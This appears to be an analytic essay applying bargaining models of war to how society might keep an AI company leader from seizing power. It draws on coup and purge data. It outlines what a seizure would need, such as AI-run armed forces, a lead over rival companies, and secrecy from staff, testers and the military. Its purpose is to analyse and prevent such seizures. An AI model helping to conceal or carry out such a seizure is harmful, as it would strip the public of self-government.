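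Small steps could also help a leader give up power safely. In the last section's model, with δ at 0.9 and d at 0.2, a leader with a 0.4 chance of winning can expect 3.2 units from a fight. If the leader surrendered control all at once and that chance fell to 0.1, the leader could count on at most 1.72 units.

Now suppose the leader gives up control in four steps, each of which lowers its chance of winning by 0.075. Society gives the leader 0.86, 0.80, 0.74 and 0.68 units over these steps, and 0.08 per period afterwards. These transfers are worth 3.2 units to the leader in total, the same as a fight. If society missed one, the leader could stop giving up control and fight with its remaining strength. The arrangement works because the two sides can choose the pace, whereas the gradual declines in the last section continued whatever they did.

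A state can't make concessions in small steps if even a slight transfer sharply changes the odds of winning a war. Fearon gives the example of two states on opposite sides of a river. Each can defend itself while it holds its own bank, but a state that gains land on the far side can quickly conquer the other. War can then break out if one state would rather fight than live with the present division forever, and its rival cares enough about the future to refuse any concession. If neither state would rather fight, the division stays as it is. So a leader's refusal to surrender control would not be enough to cause a fight.

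In Fearon's model, even a small jump in the odds can lead to war if the states are patient enough. Powell points out that this depends partly on giving war a fixed cost, which becomes trivial compared with a long enough future. If war instead destroys a fixed fraction of the value, and the side giving ground keeps what peace saves, very patient opponents are sure to fight only when the jump exceeds the last section's threshold for a single fall. That threshold is 0.25 when d is 0.2, so the leader's sudden fall from 0.4 to 0.1 would exceed it. If the other side keeps what peace saves, a smaller jump can be enough.

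These results suggest that some AI assets would be easier to hand over gradually than others. A company could surrender computing power one data centre at a time, though the odds of winning might change sharply once it had too little left to run its best models. It could also extend exclusive access to more people in stages, but if it could withdraw that access at any time, the concession would barely affect who would win.

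Model weights are harder to divide, because half of a model's weights are of little use without the rest. A company could release its older models first, but if only the newest model affected the odds, releasing that one would matter more than all the earlier releases together. Weights are also easy to copy. Giving the government a copy would strengthen it without depriving the leader of the model, and the government might never be sure that the leader had deleted every other copy.

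Fearon mentions that people may not think in finely graded probabilities. They may instead believe that they have a chance with what they hold now, but that any further concession would leave them helpless. A leader who thought this way might refuse even a small concession. Rival companies could be another obstacle, since a leader who gave computing power to the government would also be less able to compete with them.

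## Whether control of the future can be divided

Most of the deals so far have given the leader a fraction of the prize, such as 0.16 or 0.48. Those deals make sense only if the prize can be divided that finely, and it seems unlikely that control over the future can be.

Some parts of the prize are easy to share. People can split the resources transformative AI would bring, such as money, computing power and whatever the AI produces, almost as finely as they like. A rule can also divide authority over particular domains. For example, the leader might decide what the company researches, while a public body decides how the army uses AI. Final authority, the power to settle disputes between everyone else and to change the rules, is harder to divide. If two people both claimed it and disagreed, one would have to give way, and that person would not have had final authority.

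### When a side payment is enough

Fearon mentions abortion in domestic politics and the choice of which prince sits on a country's throne as issues that might not allow a compromise. He finds neither example wholly convincing. The side that doesn't get its way can often accept something else instead. Game Theory 101's *Issue Indivisibility*, a page from an online course, concludes that, because of such side payments, indivisibility explains war in theory but not in practice.

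A side payment works only if the divisible part of the prize is valuable enough. Suppose the leader has a 0.6 chance of winning a fight that would destroy a fifth of the prize (p = 0.6, d = 0.2), with no penalty for failure. The leader then needs at least 0.48 to accept a deal, and the rest of society will concede at most 0.68. Suppose also that final authority is indivisible but the two sides can split everything else. The table shows the total value the leader could receive in a deal that both sides prefer to fighting.

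| Final authority as a fraction of the prize | Leader's total if society keeps final authority | Leader's total if the leader takes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.48 to 0.60 | 0.48 to 0.68 |
| 0.6 | No deal | 0.60 to 0.68 |
| 0.7 | No deal | No deal |

If final authority makes up 0.4 of the prize's value, society can keep it and give the leader resources instead. If it makes up 0.6, the rest is worth too little to satisfy the leader, so any deal must give the leader final authority. Above 0.68, no division satisfies both sides.

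A weaker leader is much easier to compensate. A leader with a 20% chance of winning needs only 16% of the prize, so society can keep final authority unless that authority makes up more than 84% of it.

### When one side can overrule everyone

A decisive strategic advantage could make final authority worth nearly the whole prize. Its holder could confiscate anyone's resources and cancel any rule, so other people would keep only what the holder chose to leave them. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for the United States and China. In its example, each country controls 10 units of resources today. If one gained a decisive strategic advantage, it would control 10,000 units and the other would fall to 1.

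This shows that the loser's share would be insecure, not that the prize can't be divided. The winner could still leave half the resources to others, but nobody could make the winner do so.

Many countries already divide final authority in a sense, by requiring several bodies to agree before anyone can change the constitution. Because each body has a veto, they sometimes fail to agree on any change. The arrangement lasts as long as no single body has enough force behind it to ignore the others, and a decisive strategic advantage would give one side that force.

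Taking turns has the same problem. Suppose the leader held control in every other period, starting with the first, and both sides valued each period at 90% of the one before. The leader's turns would be worth about 0.53 of the total, which is within the range of 0.48 to 0.68. But the leader would have to hand over control after the first turn, having had a whole period to prepare to refuse. Elected governments do hand over power, but they depend on soldiers and officials whom a leader could replace with AI.

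### Drawing lots

Two sides can do better than fight even if they cannot divide the prize. Powell points out that a fight over an indivisible prize is a kind of lottery, in which each side has some chance of getting everything and both suffer heavy losses. They could avoid those losses by drawing lots with the same odds instead.

In the example, a fight is worth 0.48 to the leader and 0.32 to the rest of society. A peaceful random draw with the same odds as a fight, giving the leader a 0.6 chance of control, would be worth 0.6 to the leader and 0.4 to society. Both sides would prefer any draw that gave the leader a chance between 0.48 and 0.68 to a fight, so the bargaining range is the same as before, but in odds instead of shares.

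The argument applies to any costly way of deciding who gets the prize. However complicated the conflict, if both sides understand it equally well, they can agree on how likely each is to win. A lottery with those probabilities gives each side the same chance it would have in the conflict, without the damage.

Both sides would gladly agree to the draw, but the loser would then have reason to fight. A leader who accepted losing the draw would get nothing, while fighting would offer a 0.6 chance of winning and an expected value of 0.48. If society lost the draw, it could expect 0.32 from fighting. Punishing a leader who broke the agreement and then lost the fight would hardly help, because the penalty needed to deter them would be 1.2, more than the entire prize. Society could offer a losing leader a consolation payment of 0.48, but if it had that much to give, it could have kept final authority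 and made the payment without a draw.

Powell compares drawing lots for an indivisible prize to arbitration in a contract dispute. The parties save legal fees by accepting an arbitrator who is about as likely as a court to favour each of them, but arbitration achieves little if the loser can still go to court or ignore the decision. He concludes that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. If he is right, finding better ways to divide control over AI matters less than finding a way to make the losing side comply.

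If both sides dislike risk, a random draw is a poor substitute for a split, even if both would honour the result. A leader with the square-root preferences of the earlier examples would value the draw as much as a guaranteed share of 0.36, and a fight as much as a guaranteed share of 0.29. If the rest of society has the same preferences, its figures are 0.16 and 0.13. An even split, if one were possible, would give each side 0.5.

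### Prizes that people refuse to divide

It is hard to imagine a government letting a lottery decide who controls its country, however good the odds. An official who agreed to this would probably lose office at once. This fits Fearon's suspicion that the obstacle to such bargains is usually domestic politics.

Other scholars think such obstacles deserve more weight. Hassner (2025), in *War on Sacred Grounds*, examines struggles over holy places, including Jerusalem and the site at Ayodhya that both Hindus and Muslims claim. He has argued that people often regard sacred places as indivisible, and that territory seems more indivisible the longer a dispute over it lasts. Toft, who explains ethnic violence partly by attachment to homelands, argues more generally that believing something is indivisible can block a compromise as effectively as actual physical indivisibility, unless the belief is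 easy to change. Goddard thinks much depends on how the two sides justify their claims while they bargain.

The anthropologist Sosis is more optimistic in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*. From 1972, successive Israeli governments declared that Gaza was eternally united with Israel, yet Israel handed over its governance in 1993 and dismantled its settlements there in 2005. Sosis accepts that people usually cannot divide a shrine or a sacred object, which has clear boundaries. But they think of sacred land more abstractly, and their idea of it may look little like the land on a map. Negotiators can therefore sometimes divide the land while people's idea of it stays intact. He also cites research finding that symbolic concessions such as apologies can matter a lot in these conflicts, even when they have little economic value.

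None of these scholars was writing about AI, but people may feel similarly about governing themselves. Self-government is also abstract, and countries with very different constitutions claim to practise it. A public that would never accept a company leader as its ruler might still let one run a large part of the economy. How the leader argues for a share could also matter. A leader who has spent years telling employees and the public that nobody else can be trusted with the technology will find it hard to explain why sharing it is now acceptable.

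Powell would reply that some deals would still leave both sides better off, which is true on his definition because he counts a lottery as a deal even if no government would agree to one. But suppose society refuses any arrangement in which it might lose final authority. If that authority makes up 0.6 of the prize, no acceptable deal remains with a leader who has a 0.6 chance of winning. The same refusal doesn't prevent a deal when the leader's chance is 0.2, because resources alone are enough to keep the peace. So a society that cares strongly about self-government has an especially good reason to stop any leader from becoming strong.

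### A leader who wants sole control

The leader's preferences can also make the prize indivisible. Suppose a leader values only sole control, so any split is worth zero to them. If a fight is worth 0.48, this leader would fight rather than accept any split. A random draw for sole control could still prevent the fight if it gave the leader at least a 0.48 chance of winning.

Other people's power might also harm the leader, who may hate answering to anyone or sincerely believe that anyone else would use the technology disastrously. If the harm grows with the amount that others hold, the bargaining range narrows but does not close. If each part of the prize that others hold harms the leader as much as holding it would benefit them, the smallest share the leader would accept rises from 0.48 to 0.58. More generally, if the harm is h times the benefit, the width of the range is d/(1 + h). The width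 approaches zero only when the leader cares about almost nothing except depriving others, which is close to the pure conflict that Schelling expected only in a war of extermination.

A harm that stays the same however little power others hold is more dangerous. Suppose the leader suffers a harm of 0.5 if anyone else has any power. A larger share doesn't reduce this harm unless it is the whole prize, so the leader would need a share of 0.78 to give up the chance of sole control, but society will concede only 0.68. In this example, a fixed harm of more than a third of the prize rules out every split.

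| What the leader cares about | Splits that both sides prefer to a fight | Chances of sole control in a draw that both prefer |
|---|---|---|
| The size of their share | 0.48 to 0.68 | 0.48 to 0.68 |
| Only sole control | None | 0.48 to 0.68 |
| Their share, less an equal harm from what others hold | 0.58 to 0.68 | 0.58 to 0.68 |
| Their share, less 0.5 if others hold anything | None | 0.52 to 0.68 |

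Every draw in the table would still need someone to enforce it, so in practice it may be impossible to satisfy a leader who wants sole control. A society facing such a leader has to rely on keeping the leader's chance of success low or making failure worse for them.

A leader who fears what others would do with AI may be easier to influence, since evidence that others would use it safely could reduce the fear, though money would not. Good intentions do not make a seizure more likely to succeed, even if such a leader may think they justify one. In a footnote in *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) considers whether people with the correct moral views might get their way by force, and sees no reason why they would be more likely to win.

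### Agreements about shares of the future

If both sides care about resources and dislike risk, they can gain a great deal by agreeing on shares early. In Forethought's example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining the decisive strategic advantage. Both value resources logarithmically, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 1,000. An even chance of 10,000 units or 1 unit is then worth only as much to each country as a guaranteed 100, while an equal division would give each 5,000.

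The gain from a deal shrinks as one side becomes the likely winner. The table gives each amount as a percentage of all the resources.

| Stronger side's chance of the advantage | Least that the stronger side accepts | Least that the weaker side accepts | Left over for the two to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 0.90 | 39.8% | 0.03% | 60.2% |
| 0.99 | 91.2% | 0.01% | 8.8% |

An even split suits both countries as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning.

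Unlike in Powell's model, the gain from a deal in this example comes entirely from avoiding risk, because the race for the advantage destroys almost nothing. Two countries that did not mind risk would have no reason to make a deal. A lottery at the same odds would be no better than the race. The size of the gain also depends on how badly the loser does. If the loser kept 100 units instead of 1, the even gamble would be worth 1,000 guaranteed units to each side instead of 100.

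Forethought argues that both sides should want to settle as early as possible. Suppose the odds are even today, but within a year one country will have a 90% chance of winning, and nobody knows which. If the countries wait, the amount left over for them to share will fall from 98% to about 60%. Whatever the starting odds, this amount falls over time on average, provided that today's estimate reflects everything both sides know. The stronger side has some reason to hold out for better terms, but the weaker side can offer it enough to settle now.

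Forethought notes that the same reasoning could apply to companies. With its numbers, a leader with a 0.2 chance of taking everything would settle for about 6 units out of 10,000, while one with a 0.9 chance would want nearly 4,000. A government would therefore concede far less if it reached an agreement while the leader was weak. But a leader who later became strong would want to renegotiate for a larger share, which is the commitment problem again.

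The argument also assumes that one side is certain to gain a decisive strategic advantage if there is no deal. That may be a reasonable fear when two countries are racing. But if society and the leader make no deal, the law may continue to hold and nobody may take over. Society would then have much less reason to make concessions.

Forethought acknowledges the obstacles. A side that could gain a decisive advantage would have little to fear from breaking the agreement, and it might be able to build the necessary technology in secret. AI could provide new ways to enforce agreements, but these would be largely untested when the parties to an early deal had to rely on them.

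More modest agreements are possible. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But if one party has become much stronger by the time an agreement expires, the new terms will favour it. Both sides might foresee this and race to become stronger, and the original agreement could collapse before it expired.

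Unlike two countries, private people could have courts enforce a contract between them. But in most common-law countries, people generally can't sign away income from an arrangement that doesn't exist yet, so a leader could more easily trade company shares, which already exist, than a promised portion of future wealth.

People might also agree to bad terms because they do not understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar with stock markets, sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests limiting how much of their future resources people can commit, perhaps to 10%, and letting courts or AI systems cancel deals that were clearly unwise when made. It considers agreements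 between major powers the most promising kind and the hardest to achieve.

A divided future could also be dangerous. In a comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a forum post that links to the paper, a reader called OscarD worried about war, threats and wasteful competition between the powers that shared it. He would prefer the United States and China to build one superintelligence together and give it aims that both accept. Final authority would then be undivided but belong to neither country. But they would have to agree on the aims, and each would need to be sure the other had not secretly altered the system.

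### Trade between people with different values

Two sides that want different things may both be able to get almost everything they want. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a hypothetical society in which most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of world, while a minority wants to create as much wellbeing as possible throughout the universe. If the majority had the Milky Way and the minority had every other galaxy we could reach, each group would get a future very close to the best it could imagine. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* applies the same idea to power struggles between groups with different values, and recommends moral tolerance, democracy and stronger global institutions to encourage such bargains.

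The same resources can sometimes serve both sides. If one group cares only about happiness and another mainly about wisdom, they could build a society whose members are happy and wise. Forethought calls this a "hybrid good".

In the bargaining model, when the two sides value different things, the values they place on their own shares can add up to more than 1. Suppose nine-tenths of what the leader values lies in distant space and a tenth on Earth, while the rest of society has the opposite priorities. If each takes the part it cares about more, each gets 0.9 by its own standards. A fight would still be worth only 0.48 to the leader and 0.32 to the rest of society, so even a strong leader would have little reason to start one.

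The gains are much smaller when both sides want as many resources as possible for a purpose that the other considers worthless. Forethought thinks this could become more common as people grow richer, because they will have satisfied their inexpensive wants and be left with the unlimited ones. Similar values don't necessarily help. Two people who both care about worship, but of different gods, may gain less from trading with each other than with someone who cares mostly about the environment. A leader and a government could be in this position if both want final authority over the same country more than anything else, since resources in distant galaxies would be poor compensation for either.

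Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. In one of Forethought's examples, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. On moral views that give more weight to bad outcomes than to good ones, carrying out even a few such threats could cancel most of the value of the future.

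The form of the settlement also matters. If a small group holds all the power, many people will have nobody to bargain for their values. But majority rule can also prevent beneficial trades, because a majority may ban something a minority values highly even if the majority cares little about it. A company leader with unusual aims might fear this enough to reject an otherwise generous settlement, unless it protected the leader's freedom to pursue those aims even after the majority changed its mind.

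## Whether a theory about states fits a company inside a state

Fearon and Powell wrote their models for states, but a company has courts, police and an army above it. Its leader also can't threaten force openly, the way a state's leader can, and has to work with directors and employees who may disagree. These differences are reasons to doubt that the theory describes the leader's choice, but some of them make a seizure more likely.

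### Courts and police above the company

Fearon's two gunslingers can't trust a promise of peace because there is no sheriff to enforce it, but a company's leader is subject to police and courts. The police can arrest a leader who attempts a seizure, which lowers the chance of success and adds a penalty for failure. Courts can punish a leader who breaks an agreement, which makes the leader's promises easier to believe.

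The second effect matters most for a leader who is growing stronger. In the earlier example, such a leader wanted to promise to take only 0.2 of each period's value, but nobody would believe the promise because the leader could later demand 0.48. Suppose the leader signs a contract instead, and a court can impose a penalty of 0.4 per period for breaking it. The leader would gain 0.28 per period by breaking the contract, so the leader will keep it if the court has more than a 70% chance of enforcing its ruling. The government then has no reason to confront the leader early.

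Law gives the leader less protection against the government, because the government controls the police and can often change the law on which its own promise rests. Courts sometimes rule against governments, especially over property, but they can do little for a leader who was promised influence. Legal enforcement therefore makes the leader's promises more credible than society's.

Courts also need a rule to apply, and they may not have one for robot armies. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a Forethought researcher who co-wrote its report on coups, discusses whether the president could lawfully have a US robot army obey only the president. Davidson thinks this would clearly violate the spirit of the Constitution, which limits the president's control over the military. But the Constitution doesn't mention robot armies, so he isn't confident that its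 text forbids this arrangement.

### What outgrowing the law would require

The argument from law assumes that the state stays stronger than the company. In the contract example, the leader has a reason to break the agreement once the chance of enforcement falls below 70%. It might fall that far if officials hesitated to enforce a ruling because the government depended on the company's AI, even if the company couldn't defeat the army.

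Weapons manufacturers are a useful comparison because armies depend on their equipment, yet Davidson knows of none that has attempted a coup. One reason he gives is that using the weapons takes soldiers, who are strongly committed to the rule of law. The other is that several companies supply the military, so they would have to conspire with one another. AI could remove both obstacles if autonomous weapons replaced soldiers and one company's AI systems designed most of those weapons.

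A company would still face difficulties that a head of state wouldn't. A president can openly claim a right to control military AI, whereas a company would have to hide its control from its own staff, outside testers and the military. Armed forces already look for sabotage by foreign spies. They would also use hundreds of different AI systems, and Davidson thinks it might be too hard for one company to control them all. A company might not know whether it could do this until very late, which gives a cautious leader a reason not to try.

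Force alone may not be enough either. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied. The country could not function well without those people's cooperation. Sufficiently capable AI might replace them, but replacing them would take much more than control of the army.

A company that outgrew the law would therefore need at least four things:

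- armed force that does not depend on people who might refuse an order
- so large a lead that no other company's AI could help the government resist
- secrecy that lasts until the government can no longer respond
- an economy that keeps working if many people refuse to cooperate

If the four were independent and each had an even chance of being in place, the company would have all of them only about 6% of the time. They are probably not independent, because the same advance in AI could bring about several at once. But a government doesn't have to prevent all four, and it could, for example, keep humans in the armed forces or buy AI from several companies.

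Some companies have become more powerful than weak states. Davidson's example is the "banana republic", in which a rich American fruit company arranged a military coup in a poor country to protect its interests. Even that company needed soldiers to carry out the coup. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, suggests another near-precedent. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of a Russian mercenary force, marched his men towards Moscow and then gave up. Prigozhin already had an army, which no AI company has.

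The argument from law is therefore sound as long as the state can enforce its rulings, but it weakens as the company approaches the point where the state can't. If both sides can see that point coming, they face the kind of power shift that can prevent a deal.

### Threats that the leader cannot make

A state can demand territory and threaten to fight if it doesn't get it. A company leader who demanded a larger share under the same threat would probably be committing a crime, and would also reveal the plan. The government would then have strong reason to arrest the leader instead of negotiating, so there may be no opportunity to bargain.

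The theory is still relevant without negotiations, because their absence can make an attempt more likely. In the first example about the leader, both sides would have preferred any division that gave the leader between 0.15 and 0.40 to an attempt. If the leader can't ask for such a division and the government can't offer one, the leader must choose between an attempt worth 0.15 and a lawful share of 0.05. Only a severe enough penalty, or some reluctance to take risks or do harm, would then prevent an attempt.

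However, the leader may not need to make a threat. In Powell's set-up, the other side makes the offer and the leader only has to accept it or fight. A government worried about a leader's growing strength could offer better terms and give some other reason for them. It would have to guess what would satisfy the leader, so it might offer too little, as in the examples with hidden information.

A more practical objection is that conceding to people who threaten you encourages others to make threats too. In the first example, conceding 0.15 to the leader leaves the rest of society with 0.85, compared with the 0.60 it expects from a fight. But suppose that the leaders of two other companies see this, make themselves equally dangerous and receive 0.15 each. Society is then left with 0.55. It would have done slightly better to fight the first leader, if that would have discouraged the other two.

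The government could try to separate the reward from the threat, for example by offering the same terms to every AI company that accepted inspections, so that no leader gained by becoming more dangerous. These terms would take up a large share of the prize if they had to satisfy the strongest leader. Giving 0.15 of the prize to each of five leaders would use up three-quarters of it, even if four of them had never been dangerous. A government therefore has more reason to rely on punishment when it has many potential challengers, and more reason to make concessions when it faces a single strong one.

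### Lawful politics as bargaining

Leaders already bargain with governments through lobbying, contracts, equity and public office. None of these requires anyone to mention a seizure. If such bargaining raised the leader's lawful share from 0.05 to 0.16 in the first example, the leader would no longer gain by attempting one. Something like this may happen without any plan, because governments tend to listen more to companies as those companies become more important.

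But a leader's lawful influence and ability to seize power can grow at different rates. Lobbying depends on money, public opinion and personal connections, so a leader could become unpopular and lose influence while the company's AI became more powerful. Lawful politics would then widen the gap between the leader's strength and share.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model of coups and revolutions, as Powell describes it, shows how a constitutional change can serve as a concession. The poor can't credibly promise to keep taxes low. The rich have the opposite problem when they are in power and a recession makes a revolution possible. The rich can offer to raise taxes on themselves, but the threat of revolution will disappear when the economy recovers. If recessions come in one period out of five, the rich would have no reason to keep their promise in the other four.

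The rich can instead extend the vote to the poor, who are the majority and can then set taxes for themselves. The rich would permanently lose everything in a revolution, so giving up office is better for them. The poor get control of policy, which is worth more to them than a promise about it. But the arrangement isn't secure, because the rich can still mount a coup in a later recession.

A government might similarly give a company leader a formal role, such as a seat with a veto on a body that regulates AI. The leader would have more reason to trust this than a promise to consult them. But the model assumes that an office brings real control, and a government that could abolish the body at will wouldn't have given the leader much control. If the government couldn't abolish the body, the leader might use the veto to become stronger.

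People can also seize power through lawful politics. Davidson distinguishes a military coup from an "executive coup", in which a head of state gradually removes the checks on their own power, often by filling courts and legislatures with supporters. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. Davidson thinks established democracies are less well protected against executive coups than against military ones.

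A company leader isn't a head of state, but could help one or become one. Even if each step was lawful, the result wouldn't be a settlement if the rest of society had never accepted it. People often disagree about whether an executive coup has taken place until it is nearly complete, so the rest of society might not know when it had gone from bargaining over shares to losing control.

### Divided companies and divided governments

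The model treats the leader as one player and the rest of society as another. But a leader who signs an agreement on a company's behalf may need the board's approval, and the board may later replace the leader. A concession to one leader is wasted if the next one also has to be persuaded not to seize control. The government might do better to bargain with the company as a whole, but then the leader might get too little of the benefit, as the discussion of political bias showed.

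Governments change more predictably. Suppose the leader would need 0.16 of each period's value to give up the means of seizing control if the payments were certain to continue, and both sides value each period at 90% of the one before. If there is a 10% chance before each later payment that a new government will cancel the agreement permanently, the leader needs about 0.30 per period. If the chance is 25%, the leader needs 0.52. Society may be able to offer this much, because its payments stop if the agreement ends. But a new government could win more votes by cancelling a payment of 0.52 than one of 0.16, so a larger promise may also be less likely to last.

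In de Figueiredo's model, parties' willingness to honour each other's agreements depends on their chances of holding office. Each party gets 1 in a period when only its own policy is in force and a smaller amount, say 0.7, when both parties' policies are. If each party is in office half the time and always cancels the other's policies, each gets 0.5 on average, so both would rather leave the policies alone. If one party is in office 80% of the time, it averages 0.8 by cancelling the other's policies, which is more than 0.7, so cooperation fails. A company leader would therefore have more reason to trust a deal in a country where power regularly changes hands, provided that both parties were patient and had something to lose if the other retaliated.

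Employees and directors can make a seizure harder by refusing to help or by warning the authorities. But a warning isn't always more likely when more people could give one, because each can hope that someone else will take the risk. Suppose that stopping a seizure is worth 10 units to each person who knows about it, and that anyone who speaks out loses 5 units, perhaps because it ends their career. If only one person knows, that person will speak out. If two people know, and neither can tell what the other will do, each is indifferent between speaking and staying silent when both speak with probability 0.5, which leaves a 25% chance that nobody speaks. With ten people, that chance rises to about 46%. If each of the ten would lose only 1 unit by speaking out, it falls to about 8%.

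Autocracies since 1946 fit this pattern to some extent. Strong elites restrain a ruler on average. But military officers attempt fewer coups to replace the ruler when the ruling party is strong, and party officials attempt fewer when the army is strong. Party officials attempt more when the army relies on heavy vehicles, which make a coup harder for its officers. These findings are consistent with each group preferring to leave the risk to the other, though each may also hold back for fear that the other will side with the ruler.

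People's expectations of one another can determine who wins. Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to avoid killing one another and to be on the winning side. Their choices therefore depend on what they think other soldiers will do, and a minority can win if the majority doesn't realize it is one. This complicates Fearon's assumption that there is a true probability of winning, because the probability depends partly on what people believe it to be. If everyone in a government and a company is confident that a seizure would fail, their confidence makes it more likely to fail.

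The greatest weakness of the two-player model may be that part of the government could join the leader. Suppose the leader has a 0.1 chance of success alone but a 0.6 chance with the help of the head of state, and a fight destroys a fifth of the prize. An attempt is worth 0.08 to the leader alone and 0.48 to the two together. If they split the 0.48 equally, each expects 0.24, which is more than the leader's lawful share of 0.05. If the head of state's lawful share is 0.10, both gain by conspiring.

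An agreement between the company and the government could then be a seizure, even though it avoided a fight between them. The bargaining model would still apply, but with the company's leader and the head of state on one side and everyone else on the other. Legislatures, courts and rival companies would have to bargain on the public's behalf, and they might not know they needed to.

### How often people seize power within states

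Coups are the best-documented attempts to seize power inside a state. The largest current list, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, covers 1945 to early 2026 and contains 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The political scientists Jonathan Powell (not the Powell of the bargaining models) and Clayton Thyne keep a narrower list, and count a coup as successful if its organizers hold power for at least seven days. The online text *coups and regimes*, which uses their data, reports 491 attempts since 1950.

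| Data | Attempts carried out | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline Center, 1945 to early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 54% |
| Powell and Thyne's data in *coups and regimes*, since 1950 | 491 | 245 | 50% |

The totals depend on definitions and keep changing. The Cline Center added 161 events in its 2025 and 2026 updates, and found 113 of them by re-examining other researchers' lists. Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and said that substantial revisions would follow. But on both lists, attempts were uncommon and about half succeeded. The 491 attempts took place over more than 12,000 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year), or about four attempts per hundred country-years.

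A success rate of one half among attempted coups can overstate a typical potential plotter's chance, because people who expect to fail usually don't try. Suppose that 90 of 100 potential plotters have a 5% chance of success, the other 10 have a 50% chance, and only those 10 make an attempt. Half of the attempts will succeed, although the average chance among all 100 people is 9.5%. Lists of coups also leave out plots that nobody discovered. Counting the conspiracies that the Cline Center did find lowers the success rate from 54% to 41%.

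The rarity of coups fits the bargaining theory, because most people who could threaten a government seem to come to terms with it. But that rarity fits other explanations equally well. Most people lack the means to overthrow a government, and some who have the means are loyal.

We can infer little about a company leader from these figures. Modern Ghana's *Africa coups* lists ten successful coups in Africa between August 2020 and November 2025, and soldiers carried out all of them. In Niger, members of the presidential guard overthrew the president. People who succeed tend to already command armed men, and Davidson notes that coups are very rare in robust democracies. Powell and Thyne's definition covers only "the military or other elites within the state apparatus", so an attempt by a company's chief executive wouldn't appear in their data.

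No company is known to have tried to take over a powerful democracy, which is good evidence that companies could not have done so in the past. It's weak evidence about a company with AI that could replace soldiers, because no company has ever had such AI.

### When rulers weaken their rivals

Evidence on how rulers treat dangerous subordinates is more useful because it concerns the same choice between tolerating a rival and fighting. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that rulers purge their rivals when a coup seems least likely, because a strong rival would respond to a purge with a coup. In 1999, Pakistan's prime minister dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, and the army removed the prime minister within a day. Uganda's President Obote lost power in 1971 after he tried to undermine the commander of his army, Idi Amin.

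In Sudduth's model, a dictator decides how far to weaken the elites through a purge, and the elites can either mount a coup at once or wait. The purge takes effect only in the next period. Suppose that a coup would have a 0.1 chance of success today and, without a purge, a 0.4 chance later. The elites will tolerate any purge that leaves them with at least a 0.1 chance later, since they would do no better by acting now. The dictator therefore weakens them until their later chance is exactly 0.1, as long as the purge does not harm him too much. If the elites were already at their strongest, their chance would not improve later, so the dictator would leave them alone rather than provoke a coup.

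To test this, Sudduth used news reports to record purges of military officers and security officials under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. Leaders carried out purges in 320 of 3,200 leader-years, or 10%. Sudduth expected elites to be weakest just after a successful coup, because the coup has shown that many armed people support the new dictator, and potential opponents can't be sure that anyone would join them.

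The data support this. In their first year, dictators who had come to power in a coup had about a third of the odds of losing power in another coup, and about three times the odds of carrying out a purge, compared with other dictators. The ratio for purges fell to about 1.9 by the third year and 1.4 by the sixth, after which the difference was no longer statistically significant. More generally, when a country's estimated coup risk was one percentage point lower than usual, the odds of a purge were about 8% to 11% higher.

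Coups aren't random, so other differences between these dictators could explain part of the result. Sudduth points out that a more violent personality would not explain why the difference fades after a few years. The count also leaves out the punishment of officers who fought against the dictator during the coup. But the estimate of coup risk comes from a statistical model, and dictators may have seen dangers that the model left out.

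The results suggest that a government should impose controls on an AI company while the company is temporarily weak, for example after a failed product or while a rival is ahead. A company leader who expects to recover has a reason to accept controls that would provoke a stronger leader. Governments may be inclined to wait until the company is strong, because a weak company doesn't alarm anyone. Unlike Sudduth's dictators, a democratic government also needs a lawful reason to act, which may be harder to find before the danger is obvious.

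The same study suggests that people who help a leader seize control may be purged afterwards. In a second count, Sudduth excluded purges of people close to the previous ruler, to better isolate purges of the dictator's own supporters. Dictators who had come to power in a coup still had about 2.4 times the odds of carrying out such a purge in their first year. Within months of his 1969 coup in Sudan, Gaafar Nimeiry dismissed three of the officers who had put him in power. One of them later attempted his own coup, and Nimeiry's government executed him.

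A leader who needed human helpers would therefore have a commitment problem with them too. The leader could promise to share power, but no court would enforce the promise, and the helpers might expect to be dismissed once they were no longer useful. This makes a seizure that needs many people harder to organize. A leader who relied on AI instead would not have to make such promises.

Sudduth's data also offer some evidence on whether paying potential challengers works. Doubling a country's military budget is associated with about 7% lower odds of a successful coup, perhaps because well-funded officers have fewer grievances, but also with about 16% higher odds of a purge. So authoritarian governments that spend more on their armies don't seem to rely on money alone. These are only correlations, and rulers with large armies may differ from others in many ways.

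### Sharing power with people who could take it

A government might try to keep a powerful leader loyal by giving them a position in it. Paine's *The Dictator's Powersharing Dilemma* (2019) examines why this is risky. Successful coups account for 35% of authoritarian regime collapses since 1945, more than any other cause. In Africa, ethnic groups with cabinet posts or similar positions have been 2.2 times as likely as excluded groups to carry out a successful coup.

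Exclusion has its own dangers. Between 1945 and 2010, authoritarian regimes that shut out ethnic groups making up at least a quarter of the population had armed conflict in 30% of years, compared with 15% for more inclusive regimes. The comparison doesn't prove that exclusion caused the fighting, since rulers may exclude groups they already expect to rebel.

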